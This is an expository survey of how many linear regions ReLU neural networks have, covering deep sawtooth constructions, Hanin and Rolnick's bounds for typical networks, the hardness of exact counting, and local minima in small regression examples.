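*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to several inputs by treating each layer as a fold. A layer that computes $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ folds the plane along both axes, like a sheet of paper, so the four quadrants lie on top of each other. Whatever the later layers compute on the folded sheet appears four times in the original plane.

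In their construction, a layer of $n$ neurons divides them equally among the $n_0$ inputs. Each input gets $p=\lfloor n/n_0\rfloor$ neurons (rounded down), which together compute a zigzag that runs $p$ times between 0 and 1. This folds a grid of $p^{n_0}$ cubes onto a single unit cube. The next layer folds that cube in the same way, and so on until the last layer, which cuts it with hyperplanes in general position. Take $L$ hidden layers of $n_1,\dots,n_L$ neurons, all at least as wide as the input, and write $p_i$ for the number of neurons per input in layer $i$, again rounded down. The maximum number of linear regions is then at least

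$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{L-1})^{n_0}\times\Big[1+\tbinom{n_L}{1}+\cdots+\tbinom{n_L}{n_0}\Big].$$

With one input and ten layers of two neurons, the bound is $2^9\times3=1{,}536$. This exceeds the sawtooth's 1,024 regions because both neurons in the last layer make a cut. With two inputs and three layers of four neurons, the bound is $4\times4\times11=176$, whereas twelve neurons in one hidden layer make at most 79 regions.

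These results show that some functions need exponentially more neurons in a shallow network than in a deep one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact network. The deep network's 1,024 pieces also can't be set independently, because 61 parameters determine all of them.

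The advantage also depends on measuring a network's size by its number of neurons. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) use the size of the weights instead. For ReLU networks, they multiply the absolute weights along each path from input to output and add up the products. Any network that computes the ten-layer sawtooth has a total of at least 1,047,552, however many layers it has. The deep sawtooth has a large total despite using few neurons because its weights multiply from layer to layer. For functions of one input on a bounded interval, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the smallest total achievable with a single hidden layer is at most twice the smallest achievable with a deep network.

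### How much of parameter space holds such functions

Montúfar and colleagues observe that every linear region has some volume, so it persists under any sufficiently small change of the parameters. Every parameter setting with many regions, such as that of a sawtooth network, is therefore surrounded by a small ball of settings with at least as many. A random draw from a bounded part of parameter space has a positive chance of landing in that ball, although they note that the chance may be very small.

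We can see how little room there is by choosing a suitable dataset. Put one data point in the middle of each of the 1,024 pieces. Every data point then has a different activation pattern, so all networks in the same parameter region as the sawtooth have at least 1,024 input regions. But the data points closest to the first kink, at $\tfrac12$, are only $\tfrac1{2048}$ away from it. Changing one bias in the first layer by 0.0005 is enough to leave the parameter region. (This alone doesn't destroy a piece, since the kink has only moved past a data point.)

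Hanin and Rolnick tried a much larger change, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network. The noise destroyed most of the regular teeth and severely reduced the number of linear pieces. They show this with a before-and-after plot rather than a count.

The construction is fragile because a layer doubles the number of pieces only if every existing piece runs from 0 to 1. The exact shape matters much less. Telgarsky shows that any continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 doubles its peaks when composed with itself. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four neurons per layer and an uneven zigzag whose segments have lengths 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. The network still has $4^L$ pieces after $L$ layers because each segment covers the full range.

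Height is another matter. Suppose all ten tents reach only a height $h$ instead of 1. Some pieces then no longer cross $\tfrac12$, and the next layer leaves them whole. Following the pieces through the layers gives these totals:

| Height of each tent | Pieces after ten layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 628 |
| 0.75 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Nakhleh and Nowak show that when the tent's height is $\tfrac12$ or less, composition only rescales the original tent and never adds a tooth. A tent that is too high harms the count less. The excess becomes negative in the next layer, so the neurons after that shut off and flat stretches appear between the teeth.

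Noise of 0.1 easily produces errors of this size. If the second neuron's bias changes from $-0.5$ to $-0.4$, the tent peaks at $x=0.4$ with a height of only 0.8. Every tooth from the earlier layers passes through this tent, so one wrong parameter can distort hundreds of teeth. In a network with one hidden layer, the same error would move a single kink. Errors also grow from layer to layer because each layer has a slope of $\pm2$. A deviation of 0.001 after the first layer can become about 0.5 after the tenth.

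Hanin and Rolnick conclude that parameter settings that produce close to the exponential maximum number of linear pieces are numerically unstable. In randomly initialised networks, the average number of pieces on an interval grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Keeping the pieces during training

Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, accept that random networks rarely have so many pieces. Their answer is to restrict the weights so that training can't destroy them. They use tents whose height is always 1 but whose peak can be at any position $a$ between 0 and 1:

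$$T_a(x)=\frac1a[x]_+-\frac1{a(1-a)}[x-a]_+.$$

With $a=\tfrac12$, this is the tent map. Each layer has its own $a$, and gradient descent adjusts these values instead of the individual weights. A network with $d$ layers has $2^d$ linear pieces for any permitted values of $a$. The permitted settings form a surface in parameter space with about one dimension per layer. For five layers that is about five dimensions, whereas an ordinary network with five layers of four neurons has 93 parameters.

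A sawtooth by itself is rarely a useful output, so the network adds up the waves from all its layers. This extends a known method of approximating $x^2$:

$$x^2\approx x-\frac{t(x)}4-\frac{t(t(x))}{16}-\frac{t(t(t(x)))}{64}-\cdots$$

After $k$ waves, the right-hand side agrees with $x^2$ at $2^k+1$ evenly spaced points and differs from it by at most $4^{-(k+1)}$ between them. With ten waves the error is at most $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Moving the peaks produces other convex curves. Milkert and colleagues compute the size of each wave from the peak positions, using a formula that gives the sum a continuous slope in the limit of infinite depth. Two more neurons in each layer carry the running sum and the biases.

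The guarantee of $2^d$ pieces covers only this restricted phase, which they call pretraining. Afterwards they remove the restriction and train all the weights in the usual way. They expect the pieces to remain if pretraining has brought the network close to a good solution.

They tested networks on four curves that are convex or concave between 0 and 1. Each network had five hidden layers of four neurons, which guaranteed it 32 pieces, and was trained on 500 points. The table gives the lowest mean squared error from 30 runs.

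| Target | Standard random start | Tent start, no pretraining | Tent start with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.6\times10^{-7}$ | $7.9\times10^{-8}$ |
| $x^{11}$ | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $8.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Quarter period of a sine | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ | $5.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| $\tanh(3x)$ | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | $6.8\times10^{-8}$ |

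Pretraining lowered the best error by a factor of 25 to 890. The gap in average error was far larger, but mainly because about half of the standard networks collapsed when all the neurons in some layer shut off. After training on only ten points, the best pretrained networks also had errors 3 to 43 times lower on ten new points in between.

The extra pieces probably don't explain all of this. By the usual estimate for piecewise linear fits, a single hidden layer of 20 neurons with well-placed kinks could fit $x^3$ with an error of about $6\times10^{-8}$, slightly better than the pretrained network. So the standard networks fit $x^3$ far less accurately than even a shallow network of the same size could.

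Milkert and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary training doesn't produce more pieces. In one of their standard networks, no neuron in the first two layers switches anywhere between 0 and 1. A tiny change to the weights wouldn't make one switch there either, so the number of pieces stays the same and gradient descent gets no signal to increase it.

The method can directly represent only curves that are partly self-similar, and it can't approximate many convex functions at any depth. To fit more functions, Milkert and colleagues use several of the small networks as components of a larger one. The difference of two components fit the non-convex curve $x^3-x$ with an error of $5.5\times10^{-7}$, compared with $8\times10^{-6}$ for a standard network of the same width and depth. Two components also did better on a convex function of two inputs, the cube of the distance from the origin, with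 an error of $3.5\times10^{-6}$ instead of $1.5\times10^{-4}$.

On practical tasks the advantage mostly disappeared. When Milkert and colleagues built their components into the final layers of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, it learned faster at first on the ImageNet photo collection but ended with about the same accuracy as the ordinary version. Results were also comparable on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In predicting the strength of concrete from eight measurements, their network had a higher test loss than a standard one, 22.3 against 21.2, when all weights could change freely. It had a lower loss, 30.1 against 40.8, only when both networks had to keep their neurons in separate groups of four. They suggest that image classification may not need such precise boundaries, and that a large regression problem would be a better test.

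## Hanin and Rolnick's count of input regions in typical networks

The sawtooth network shows how many input regions carefully chosen parameters can produce. A network whose weights and biases are all zero has only one region. In two papers from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick studied where typical networks fall between these extremes, both at random initialisation and after training. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* studies the regions along a line and the boundaries between regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* counts regions in input spaces of any dimension. In both papers, the average count depends mainly on the number of neurons and hardly at all on the number of layers.

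### Regions along a line

In a network with one input, a new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. A neuron's pre-activation is $g(x)+b$, where $b$ is its bias and $g(x)$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron switches where $g(x)$ crosses $-b$, so it can switch many times only if $g$ repeatedly crosses that one value.

With a random bias, this is rare. Suppose that $g$ has slope $2$ or $-2$ everywhere between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and that $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-2$ and $2$. If $g$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back once, the neuron switches twice with probability $\tfrac14$ and otherwise not at all, so the average is half a switch. If $g$ instead has 100 teeth of height 0.01 with the same slopes, the neuron can switch 200 times, but only if $-b$ lies between 0 and 0.01. This has probability $\tfrac1{400}$, so the average is still half a switch.

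In general, let $\rho$ be the probability density of $b$ given all the other parameters. The neuron's average number of switches on an interval $I$ is then

$$\int_I \mathbb{E}\big[\,|g'(x)|\;\rho(-g(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

If the average absolute slope of $g$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ and the density never exceeds $C_{\text{bias}}$, this is at most $C_{\text{grad}}C_{\text{bias}}$ times the length of $I$. Summing over the neurons gives an upper bound on the average number of regions that is proportional to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick prove a lower bound of the same form for randomly initialised networks, and the result extends to any fixed line or curve in a higher-dimensional input space.

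A neuron can therefore add many regions in two ways. Its pre-activation can swing many times over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. In the tenth layer of the sawtooth, the slopes are $\pm512$, and any threshold between 0 and 1 gives 512 switches. Or it can swing many times over a narrow range, but then the bias has to fall within that range. Hanin and Rolnick consider both unlikely at a proper initialisation and hard for gradient descent to learn.

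For very wide networks with one input, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, work out the average exactly. They draw the weights from a normal distribution with variance $2/\text{fan-in}$, where the fan-in is the number of values a neuron takes in, and the biases from one with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. They then follow the correlation between a neuron's pre-activations at two nearby inputs from layer to layer. The chance that the two have opposite signs is the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by $\pi$. In layer $\ell$, this gives an average number of switches per unit length of

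$$\frac1\pi\cdot\frac{s}{x^2+s^2},\qquad s=\sigma_b\sqrt{\ell/2}.$$

Over the whole line this adds up to exactly 1 in every layer. A first-layer neuron always switches once, while a deeper one may switch several times or never. Depth only spreads the switches out. Half of them lie within $s$ of zero, where $s$ is about $0.7\sigma_b$ in the first layer and $2\sigma_b$ in the eighth. So a network with ten very wide layers has, on average, about as many linear pieces along the line as a single-layer network with the same total number of neurons.

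### Boundary size and the distance to the nearest boundary

The boundaries between regions are lines with a length when the network has two inputs, surfaces with an area when it has three, and so on. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average size of the boundaries per unit volume of input space is also roughly proportional to the number of neurons.

This limits how close a typical input is to a boundary. The points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundaries fill a volume of at most about $2\varepsilon$ times the boundary size. With $N$ neurons, we can set $\varepsilon$ to a constant divided by $N$ so that these points fill no more than half the space. A random input then has at least an even chance of being farther than $\varepsilon$ from every boundary, so the mean distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by $N$.

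To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of various sizes on the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks reached test accuracies of 95–98%. Within a region every pre-activation $z$ is linear, so the distance from $x$ to the nearest boundary is the smallest value of $|z(x)|/\lVert\nabla z(x)\rVert$ over all neurons. Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the training images, and averaged over 12 runs. The mean distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. Real images gave similar results.

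A rough calculation explains the starting value. The biases in these networks start very close to zero, so the distance from an input $x$ to the boundary of a single neuron in any layer is about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{784}$ times the absolute value of a standard normal variable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical $\lVert x\rVert$ is about 9.4, and the smallest of $N$ such distances averages about $0.42/N$.

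Hanin and Rolnick connect this distance to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Two inputs closer together than the typical distance probably lie in the same region, and the network is unlikely to classify them differently. But for 192 neurons the measured distances are only about 0.002 to 0.008, so being in the same region protects only against extremely small changes.

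The mean distance grew quickly early in training and then shrank slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the networks first learn general patterns, which needs only large regions, and later fit individual images with smaller ones.

### The bound for several inputs

The main theorem of the second paper concerns the number of input regions in a cube $C$ of input space. For a network with $n$ inputs and $N\ge n$ hidden neurons, Hanin and Rolnick prove that

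$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of input regions in } C]}{\text{volume of } C}\;\le\;\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}$$

for every sufficiently large cube. If $N$ is smaller than $n$, the bound is $2^N$ instead. The network must have one output and no tied weights, which excludes convolutional networks, but it doesn't need every possible connection between neighbouring layers. The number $T$ depends only on the constants $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ in the following conditions on the random parameters:

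1. The weights have a joint probability density. This excludes exact coincidences, such as two weights that are always equal.
2. Any group of biases has a density given all the weights and all the other biases. Each bias therefore keeps some randomness of its own.
3. For every neuron $z$, every input $x$ and every $m\ge1$, the average of $\lVert\nabla z(x)\rVert^m$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$. This limits how steep the pre-activations are.
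4. For any $k$ neurons, the joint density of their biases, given all the other parameters, is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$. This prevents the biases from concentrating on particular values.

Taken literally, the third condition would mean that the gradient never exceeds $C_{\text{grad}}$, which is false for normally distributed weights. But the proof only uses powers up to the number of inputs, and a finite constant exists for these.

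The proof bounds the number of regions by counting their corners. With two inputs, the boundaries divide a square into convex polygons, each with at least one corner. A corner lies where the boundaries of two neurons cross, where a boundary meets the edge of the square, or at a corner of the square. At most four regions meet at a crossing, so the number of regions is at most four times the number of corners. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs of neurons, and the third and fourth conditions limit the average number of times their boundaries cross per unit area for each pair.

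With $n$ inputs, $n$ neurons must switch at the same point to make a corner inside the cube. The formula comes from the roughly $N^n/n!$ ways to choose these neurons. At most $2^n$ regions meet at such a corner, and the constant $T$ includes this factor.

### Why depth drops out

The number of layers doesn't appear in the bound, although it could enter through $C_{\text{grad}}$ if gradients grew from layer to layer. The usual weight variance of $2/\text{fan-in}$ prevents this in wide networks. About half the neurons in a layer are off and pass on no gradient. The factor of 2 offsets this loss, so the gradient of a pre-activation with respect to the input has the same average squared size in every layer.

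Inside each region made by the earlier layers, a later neuron's boundary is flat. Its steepness and direction vary in roughly the same way as those of a first-layer boundary. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expect a neuron in any layer to add about the same number of regions on average. Over the whole input space, the total should then be close to the count for one hidden layer, roughly $N^n/n!$. This part of the argument is heuristic and treats the boundaries of neurons in the same layer as independent, which is reasonable only when layers are wide.

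Very narrow, deep networks are an exception to the guarantee. At initialisation, the bound on $C_{\text{grad}}$ grows exponentially with the sum $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$, where $n_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$. Ten layers of 100 neurons give a sum of 0.1, but ten layers of two neurons, as in the sawtooth network, give 5. At a fixed width, the theorem therefore allows the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a network needs a small sum anyway, because otherwise its outputs and gradients are too unstable for training to start.

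Hanin and Rolnick also believe that depth affects how much the count varies, although they don't prove it. With one hidden layer in general position, every random draw gives the same number of regions, while in deeper networks the number differs from draw to draw.

### Networks without biases

Programmers often set all biases to zero at initialisation. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because no finite $C_{\text{bias}}$ exists, but Hanin and Rolnick show that removing the biases cannot increase the total number of regions.

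In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number. No neuron switches on or off, so each region is a cone that extends from the origin. Suppose we pick a point in each cone and then add arbitrary biases to the network. If we scale the points up enough, the biases become negligible and each point keeps its activation pattern. The network with biases therefore has at least as many regions.

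The actual difference is larger than this argument requires, because every cone meets the surface of a cube around the origin, and that surface has one dimension fewer than the input space. The count without biases should therefore grow like $N^{n-1}$ instead of $N^n$. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 96 neurons has 192 regions without biases and 4,657 with them.

Multiplying all the biases by the same positive number enlarges or shrinks the pattern of regions without changing their total number. But it changes how many lie in a given cube, which is why $C_{\text{bias}}$ appears in the theorem.

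### Counts during training

In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST networks, the average number of regions along a line through input space stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs of training. They counted the regions along infinite lines through the origin and a random training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. The average count was very close to the number of neurons at initialisation, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered. If training could produce something like the sawtooth, the number of regions should climb as the network learns.

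Counts on infinite planes through the origin and two training images followed the same pattern. They started near $N^2/2$, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons, then dipped and rebounded. Hanin and Rolnick averaged over ten runs with five planes each.

These starting counts give little information about the network near the data. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so nearly all the switches were very close to the origin. On a line from the origin to a typical image, half the switches of first-layer neurons lie within about the first 0.2% of the distance, again for pixel values between 0 and 1. Hanin and Rolnick observe the same thing in a plane, where the regions look like cones outside a small radius around the origin. During training the biases grow and this radius expands, so the locations of the regions can change greatly even when the total number is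 stable.

Counting regions on a plane that avoids the origin gives an independent check. Hanin and Rolnick did this for a network with 192 neurons, in a square around three training images, and found on the order of $192^2$ regions, or about 37,000. In general position, 192 lines divide a plane into exactly 18,529 regions.

MNIST is an easy task, and a network might not need many regions to solve it. Hanin and Rolnick therefore tested memorisation, where extra regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network could fit only by memorising individual images. The network had three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in all, and the prediction was about 96 regions along a line. Over 40 runs, with 100 lines in each, the count stayed close to the prediction. Networks that had to memorise more labels ended with slightly more regions.

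In a harder test, the same architecture was trained for 2,000 epochs to memorise random binary labels for random points in the plane. The count covers the entire input space, not just a slice. The formula $N^2/2!$ predicts 4,608 regions, and the exact number for one hidden layer is 4,657. The construction of Montúfar and colleagues could give a network of this shape more than 34 million regions.

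Hanin and Rolnick report that the networks started with about 4,608 regions, and that this count grew by only a small factor as they memorised more points. With too many points, training failed. They repeated the test on 5,000 points with different learning rates and initial weight sizes. No learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the starting count, and a rate of 0.01 was too high for the network to learn. Larger initial weights gave somewhat more regions at a given accuracy but made high accuracy harder to reach.

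This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't greatly increase the number of regions, even when a complicated function would fit the data better. It is weaker evidence that training can't produce more regions when the task requires them. The network had only 2,241 parameters for 5,000 random labels, so a lack of parameters could explain a failure to fit them. The network also started with almost as many regions as there were data points, and it isn't clear that memorising the labels would take many more.

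### The difficulty of exact counting

Hanin and Rolnick count regions by adding neurons one at a time and checking which regions each new boundary cuts. The method is exact, but it requires a list of all the regions, which becomes enormous in high dimensions. This is one reason they count regions on lines and planes in input space.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the problem in general, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. Even with one hidden layer, exact counting is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds for all six definitions of a region that they compare. (Hanin and Rolnick's two papers use definitions that leave out patterns confined to a thin set.)

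A formula immediately gives the number of regions for hyperplanes in general position, so the hard cases are special arrangements in which many hyperplanes meet in the same place. For some of them, counting the regions amounts to counting the ways to put an arrow on every edge of a graph without creating a cycle.

Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-hard. To prove this, Stargalla and colleagues turn any logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere except in small bumps around the assignments that make the formula true. If no such assignment exists, the network has a single linear region. An efficient test for a second region would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

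The number of linear regions is hard even to approximate. For networks with three or more hidden layers and $n$ inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $2^n$, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, but Stargalla and colleagues suggest that networks trained by gradient descent might be easier to handle because they seem to have fewer regions.

### Complete counts in four and five dimensions

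A complete count is still feasible for small networks with a few inputs. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) start from one region, find its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until no new regions appear. They applied this method to networks they had trained to separate three random clusters of points.

Their counts allow a direct test of the idea that, for a given number of neurons, the number of regions does not depend on depth. The table compares the average counts for trained networks with four inputs to the exact number of regions when the same number of neurons is placed in one hidden layer.

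| Neurons | Arrangement | Average count after training | Count for one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 layers of 8 | 2,245 | 2,517 |
| 16 | 4 layers of 4 | 448 | 2,517 |
| 32 | 2 layers of 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 32 | 4 layers of 8 | 35,767 | 41,449 |
| 48 | 3 layers of 16 | 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 64 | 4 layers of 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 |

Most of the deep networks have about as many regions as a network with one hidden layer. With four layers of 16 neurons, the construction of Montúfar and colleagues would give at least 42 billion regions. The main exception is the network with four layers of four neurons, which has far fewer regions than a single layer would. This is probably because when two neurons in a layer are off, only the other two pass anything on, so the boundaries from later layers can't cut the region in all four dimensions. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for narrow,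 deep networks, which would allow a higher count, but this network's count is lower.

With five inputs, networks with two layers of 16 have about 11% more regions than the one-layer networks, while those with four layers of 16 have only about 60% as many. The counts also vary from network to network, as Hanin and Rolnick expected. For four layers of eight with four inputs, the standard deviation is 9,494, more than a quarter of the average. Part of this variation may come from the training data, because Gaines and Bi generated new clusters for different runs. The clusters were also an easy task, so these networks had little need for more regions.

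Gaines and Bi were mainly interested in how the regions fit together. They prove that, for any width and depth and almost every choice of parameters, regions have at most $2n$ neighbours on average, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A two-dimensional square grid illustrates the limit, since every square has four neighbours.

For straight lines in a plane, we can check the result by counting. If $m$ lines are in general position, the others cut each one into $m$ pieces, making $m^2$ pieces. Each piece separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is $2m^2$ divided by the number of regions. Three lines that form a triangle give $18/7\approx2.6$, and 100 lines give $20{,}000/5{,}051\approx3.96$. To extend the result to bent boundaries, Gaines and Bi remove one neuron of the last layer at a time and track which regions merge.

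The trained networks were close to the limit. Networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons averaged 7.85 neighbours per region, compared with a maximum of 8. So adding neurons creates more regions, but a typical region still has only about $2n$ sides.

It also takes surprisingly few steps to get from one region to another. Gaines and Bi prove that if the widest of $L$ hidden layers has $m$ neurons, the number of boundary crossings needed is at most of order $m^L$, regardless of the number of inputs. The real distances are much shorter. For networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they estimate that the two most distant regions are about 76 crossings apart with four inputs and 71 with five, even though the network with five inputs has eight times as many regions.

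Regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi observed this in networks trained on California house prices, with all eight inputs, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they examined only the last layers. They do not settle on a cause. Size may explain part of the difference, because a large region is more likely to contain a data point and also tends to have more sides.

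### What the average leaves open

The theorem bounds an average over random parameters, so it doesn't rule out networks with far more regions than average. Such networks are rare, since at most 1% of random draws can have more than 100 times the average number of regions. But training changes the parameters from their initial random values, and it might move them towards one of these exceptions.

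Formally, the theorem also covers trained networks. Its conditions allow strong correlations between parameters, so we can apply it to the distribution of parameters that training produces from a random start. However, $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$ may grow during training, and Hanin and Rolnick don't prove that these constants stay bounded. They believe that $C_{\text{grad}}$ stays bounded in extremely wide networks, which train almost like linear models, but they had not checked all the details.

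The bound can hold and still be too loose to be useful. A sawtooth network with noise of standard deviation 0.001 on every parameter meets all the conditions on the biases, but $C_{\text{bias}}$ is about 400 and the slopes in the tenth layer are about 512. The bound then allows roughly 200,000 switches per neuron on the unit interval. Training can also push biases toward particular values. In the three-point network, gradient descent moved both kinks onto the middle data point, which almost fixed the ratio of the bias to the weight.

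For the full MNIST input space, the theorem gives no useful limit even at initialisation. A network with 192 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, so the bound is $2^{192}$, the number of conceivable activation patterns. A single hidden layer of 192 neurons in general position already has that many regions, so a deeper network with the same number of neurons cannot have more. The MNIST results therefore concern lines and planes, where the number of neurons is much larger than the dimension.

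### Whether depth helps optimisation instead

Hanin and Rolnick end by suggesting why deep networks work well in practice. If depth doesn't give typical networks more regions, it may help more by making good functions easier to find (optimisation) than by making more functions available (expressivity).

Some evidence fits this view. Hanin and Rolnick cite Ba and Caruana, who found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate trained deep ones. The shallow networks could therefore represent these functions, and the difficulty was learning them from the original data.

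But the region counts alone don't support the conclusion. They don't measure how fast deep and shallow networks train or how low their losses become. Equal counts also don't imply equal expressivity. With two inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 96 neurons has 385 parameters, while a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each has 2,241. Both typically produce about 4,600 regions, but the deeper network allows far more freedom in where the regions lie and which linear function it computes on each.

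Depth can also make optimisation harder. Milkert and colleagues point out that random initialisation is more likely to shut off an entire layer in a deeper ReLU network, which blocks the gradient. Their tent networks suggest that the additional expressivity of depth can be useful when training preserves it. These networks fitted simple curves far more accurately than ordinary networks of the same size and outperformed them during pretraining on ImageNet.

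## A two-point regression with a bad local minimum

Even a single neuron with one weight can have a bad local minimum, and its input regions don't reveal it. Let the network be $f(x)=[wx]_+$, and let the data be $x=1$ with desired output 1 and $x=-1$ with desired output 2. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\big([w]_+-1\big)^2+\tfrac12\big([-w]_+-2\big)^2.$$

The parameter space is a line. Both data points have their parameter boundary at $w=0$, so there are two parameter regions.

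If $w$ is positive, the neuron is on at $x=1$ and off at $x=-1$. The loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+2$, with a minimum of $2$ at $w=1$. If $w$ is negative, the neuron is on only at $x=-1$. The loss is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(w+2)^2$, with a minimum of $0.5$ at $w=-2$. In each region the neuron can fit one data point exactly, but it outputs zero at the other.

Therefore $w=1$ is a bad local minimum, because any small change to $w$ raises the loss, but the loss is lower at $w=-2$. Between the two minima the loss rises to 2.5 at $w=0$, so gradient descent with small steps converges to $w=1$ from every positive start. Larger steps can cross $w=0$. For example, with a step size of 1.5, gradient descent goes from $w=4$ to $w=-0.5$ in one step, then converges to $w=-2$.

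The input partition is the same at both minima. For every nonzero $w$, the neuron switches at $x=0$, so the input regions are the positive and negative half-lines, which are also the linear regions. The minima differ in which half-line the neuron is active on.

### Ten neurons instead of one

Now take $d$ neurons with separate weights and fix all the output weights at 1, so that $f(x)=\sum_i[w_ix]_+$. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights and $N$ the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The network outputs $P$ at $x=1$ and $N$ at $x=-1$, so the loss is

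$$L=\tfrac12(P-1)^2+\tfrac12(N-2)^2.$$

Each weight has a boundary at zero, which gives $2^d$ parameter regions, one for each choice of signs. A region with at least one positive and one negative weight contains settings with $P=1$ and $N=2$, where the loss is zero. If all the weights are positive, $N$ is zero and the loss is at least 2. If they are all negative, $P$ is zero and the loss is at least $0.5$. For $d=10$, these are the only two of the 1,024 regions without a zero-loss solution.

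The other 1,022 regions contain no bad local minima either. The slope of the loss with respect to any positive weight is $P-1$, so $P=1$ at any local minimum with a positive weight. Likewise, $N=2$ at any local minimum with a negative weight.

The remaining points are on the boundaries, where some weight is zero. Raising that weight changes the loss at the rate $P-1$, and lowering it does so at the rate $N-2$. Neither rate can be negative at a local minimum, so $P \ge 1$ and $N \ge 2$. The network then has weights of both signs, so the loss is zero by the previous argument. With three neurons, for example, $(1,-2,0)$ is a global minimum on a boundary.

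All 1,024 regions have the same size and shape. If the initial weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, training has about a 0.2% chance of starting in one of the two bad regions. The input partition is two half-lines in both good and bad regions, for any nonzero weights.

Gradient flow that starts in a bad region may stay there or leave. With two neurons, weights that start at $(0.3,\,0.2)$ rise equally and stop at $(0.55,\,0.45)$, a bad local minimum. Weights that start at $(3,\,0.5)$ fall equally, because $P$ is too large. When the second weight reaches zero, $P$ is still 2.5, so the second weight becomes negative and the loss goes to zero. The flow can't move from a good region into a bad one, because the positive weights shrink only while $P$ exceeds 1, so the last of them never reaches zero. The same holds for the negative weights.

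### Minima within one region

*Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1* (Liu, 2020) proves that if a network has one hidden layer and the loss is a convex function of its output, every local minimum inside a parameter region has the lowest loss in that region. Such a minimum can therefore be bad only if another region has a lower loss.

This isn't obvious when the output weights also change, because the network is then multilinear and the loss need not be convex even within a region. Liu's proof treats each product $r_i=a_iw_i$ as one vector, where $a_i$ is the output weight of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ includes its bias. Within a region the outputs are linear in these vectors, so the loss is convex in them. The remaining step is to show that the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to each $r_i$ is zero at a local minimum.

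The gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $a_ig_i$, so $g_i$ must be zero if $a_i$ isn't. If $a_i$ is zero, changing $w_i$ has no effect on the output, and every nearby value of $w_i$ also gives a local minimum. The derivative with respect to $a_i$, which is $g_i\cdot w_i$, must then be zero for all these values of $w_i$, and this is possible only if $g_i=0$.

The minima of a region can take several forms. Adding a bias to the single neuron, $f(x)=[wx+b]_+$, gives four parameter regions for the same two data points:

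| Neuron is on at | Minima in the region | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both points | The point $w=-\tfrac12$, $b=\tfrac32$ | 0 |
| $x=1$ only | Part of the line $w+b=1$ | 2 |
| $x=-1$ only | Part of the line $b-w=2$ | 0.5 |
| Neither point | The whole region | 2.5 |

One neuron can now fit the data exactly, but the old bad minimum remains as a line of minima, and there are two more kinds of bad minima. Liu works through an equivalent example in which both labels are 1.

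A region may also have no minimum. If the desired output at $x=-1$ were $-2$, the best fit for a neuron that is on at both points would require it to output $-2$ there, which it cannot do while on. The loss in that region keeps falling towards the boundary, and gradient descent leaves the region. For squared error, Liu derives a general test from this, which is to solve the least-squares problem for a given activation pattern and then check whether any of the solutions produces that pattern.

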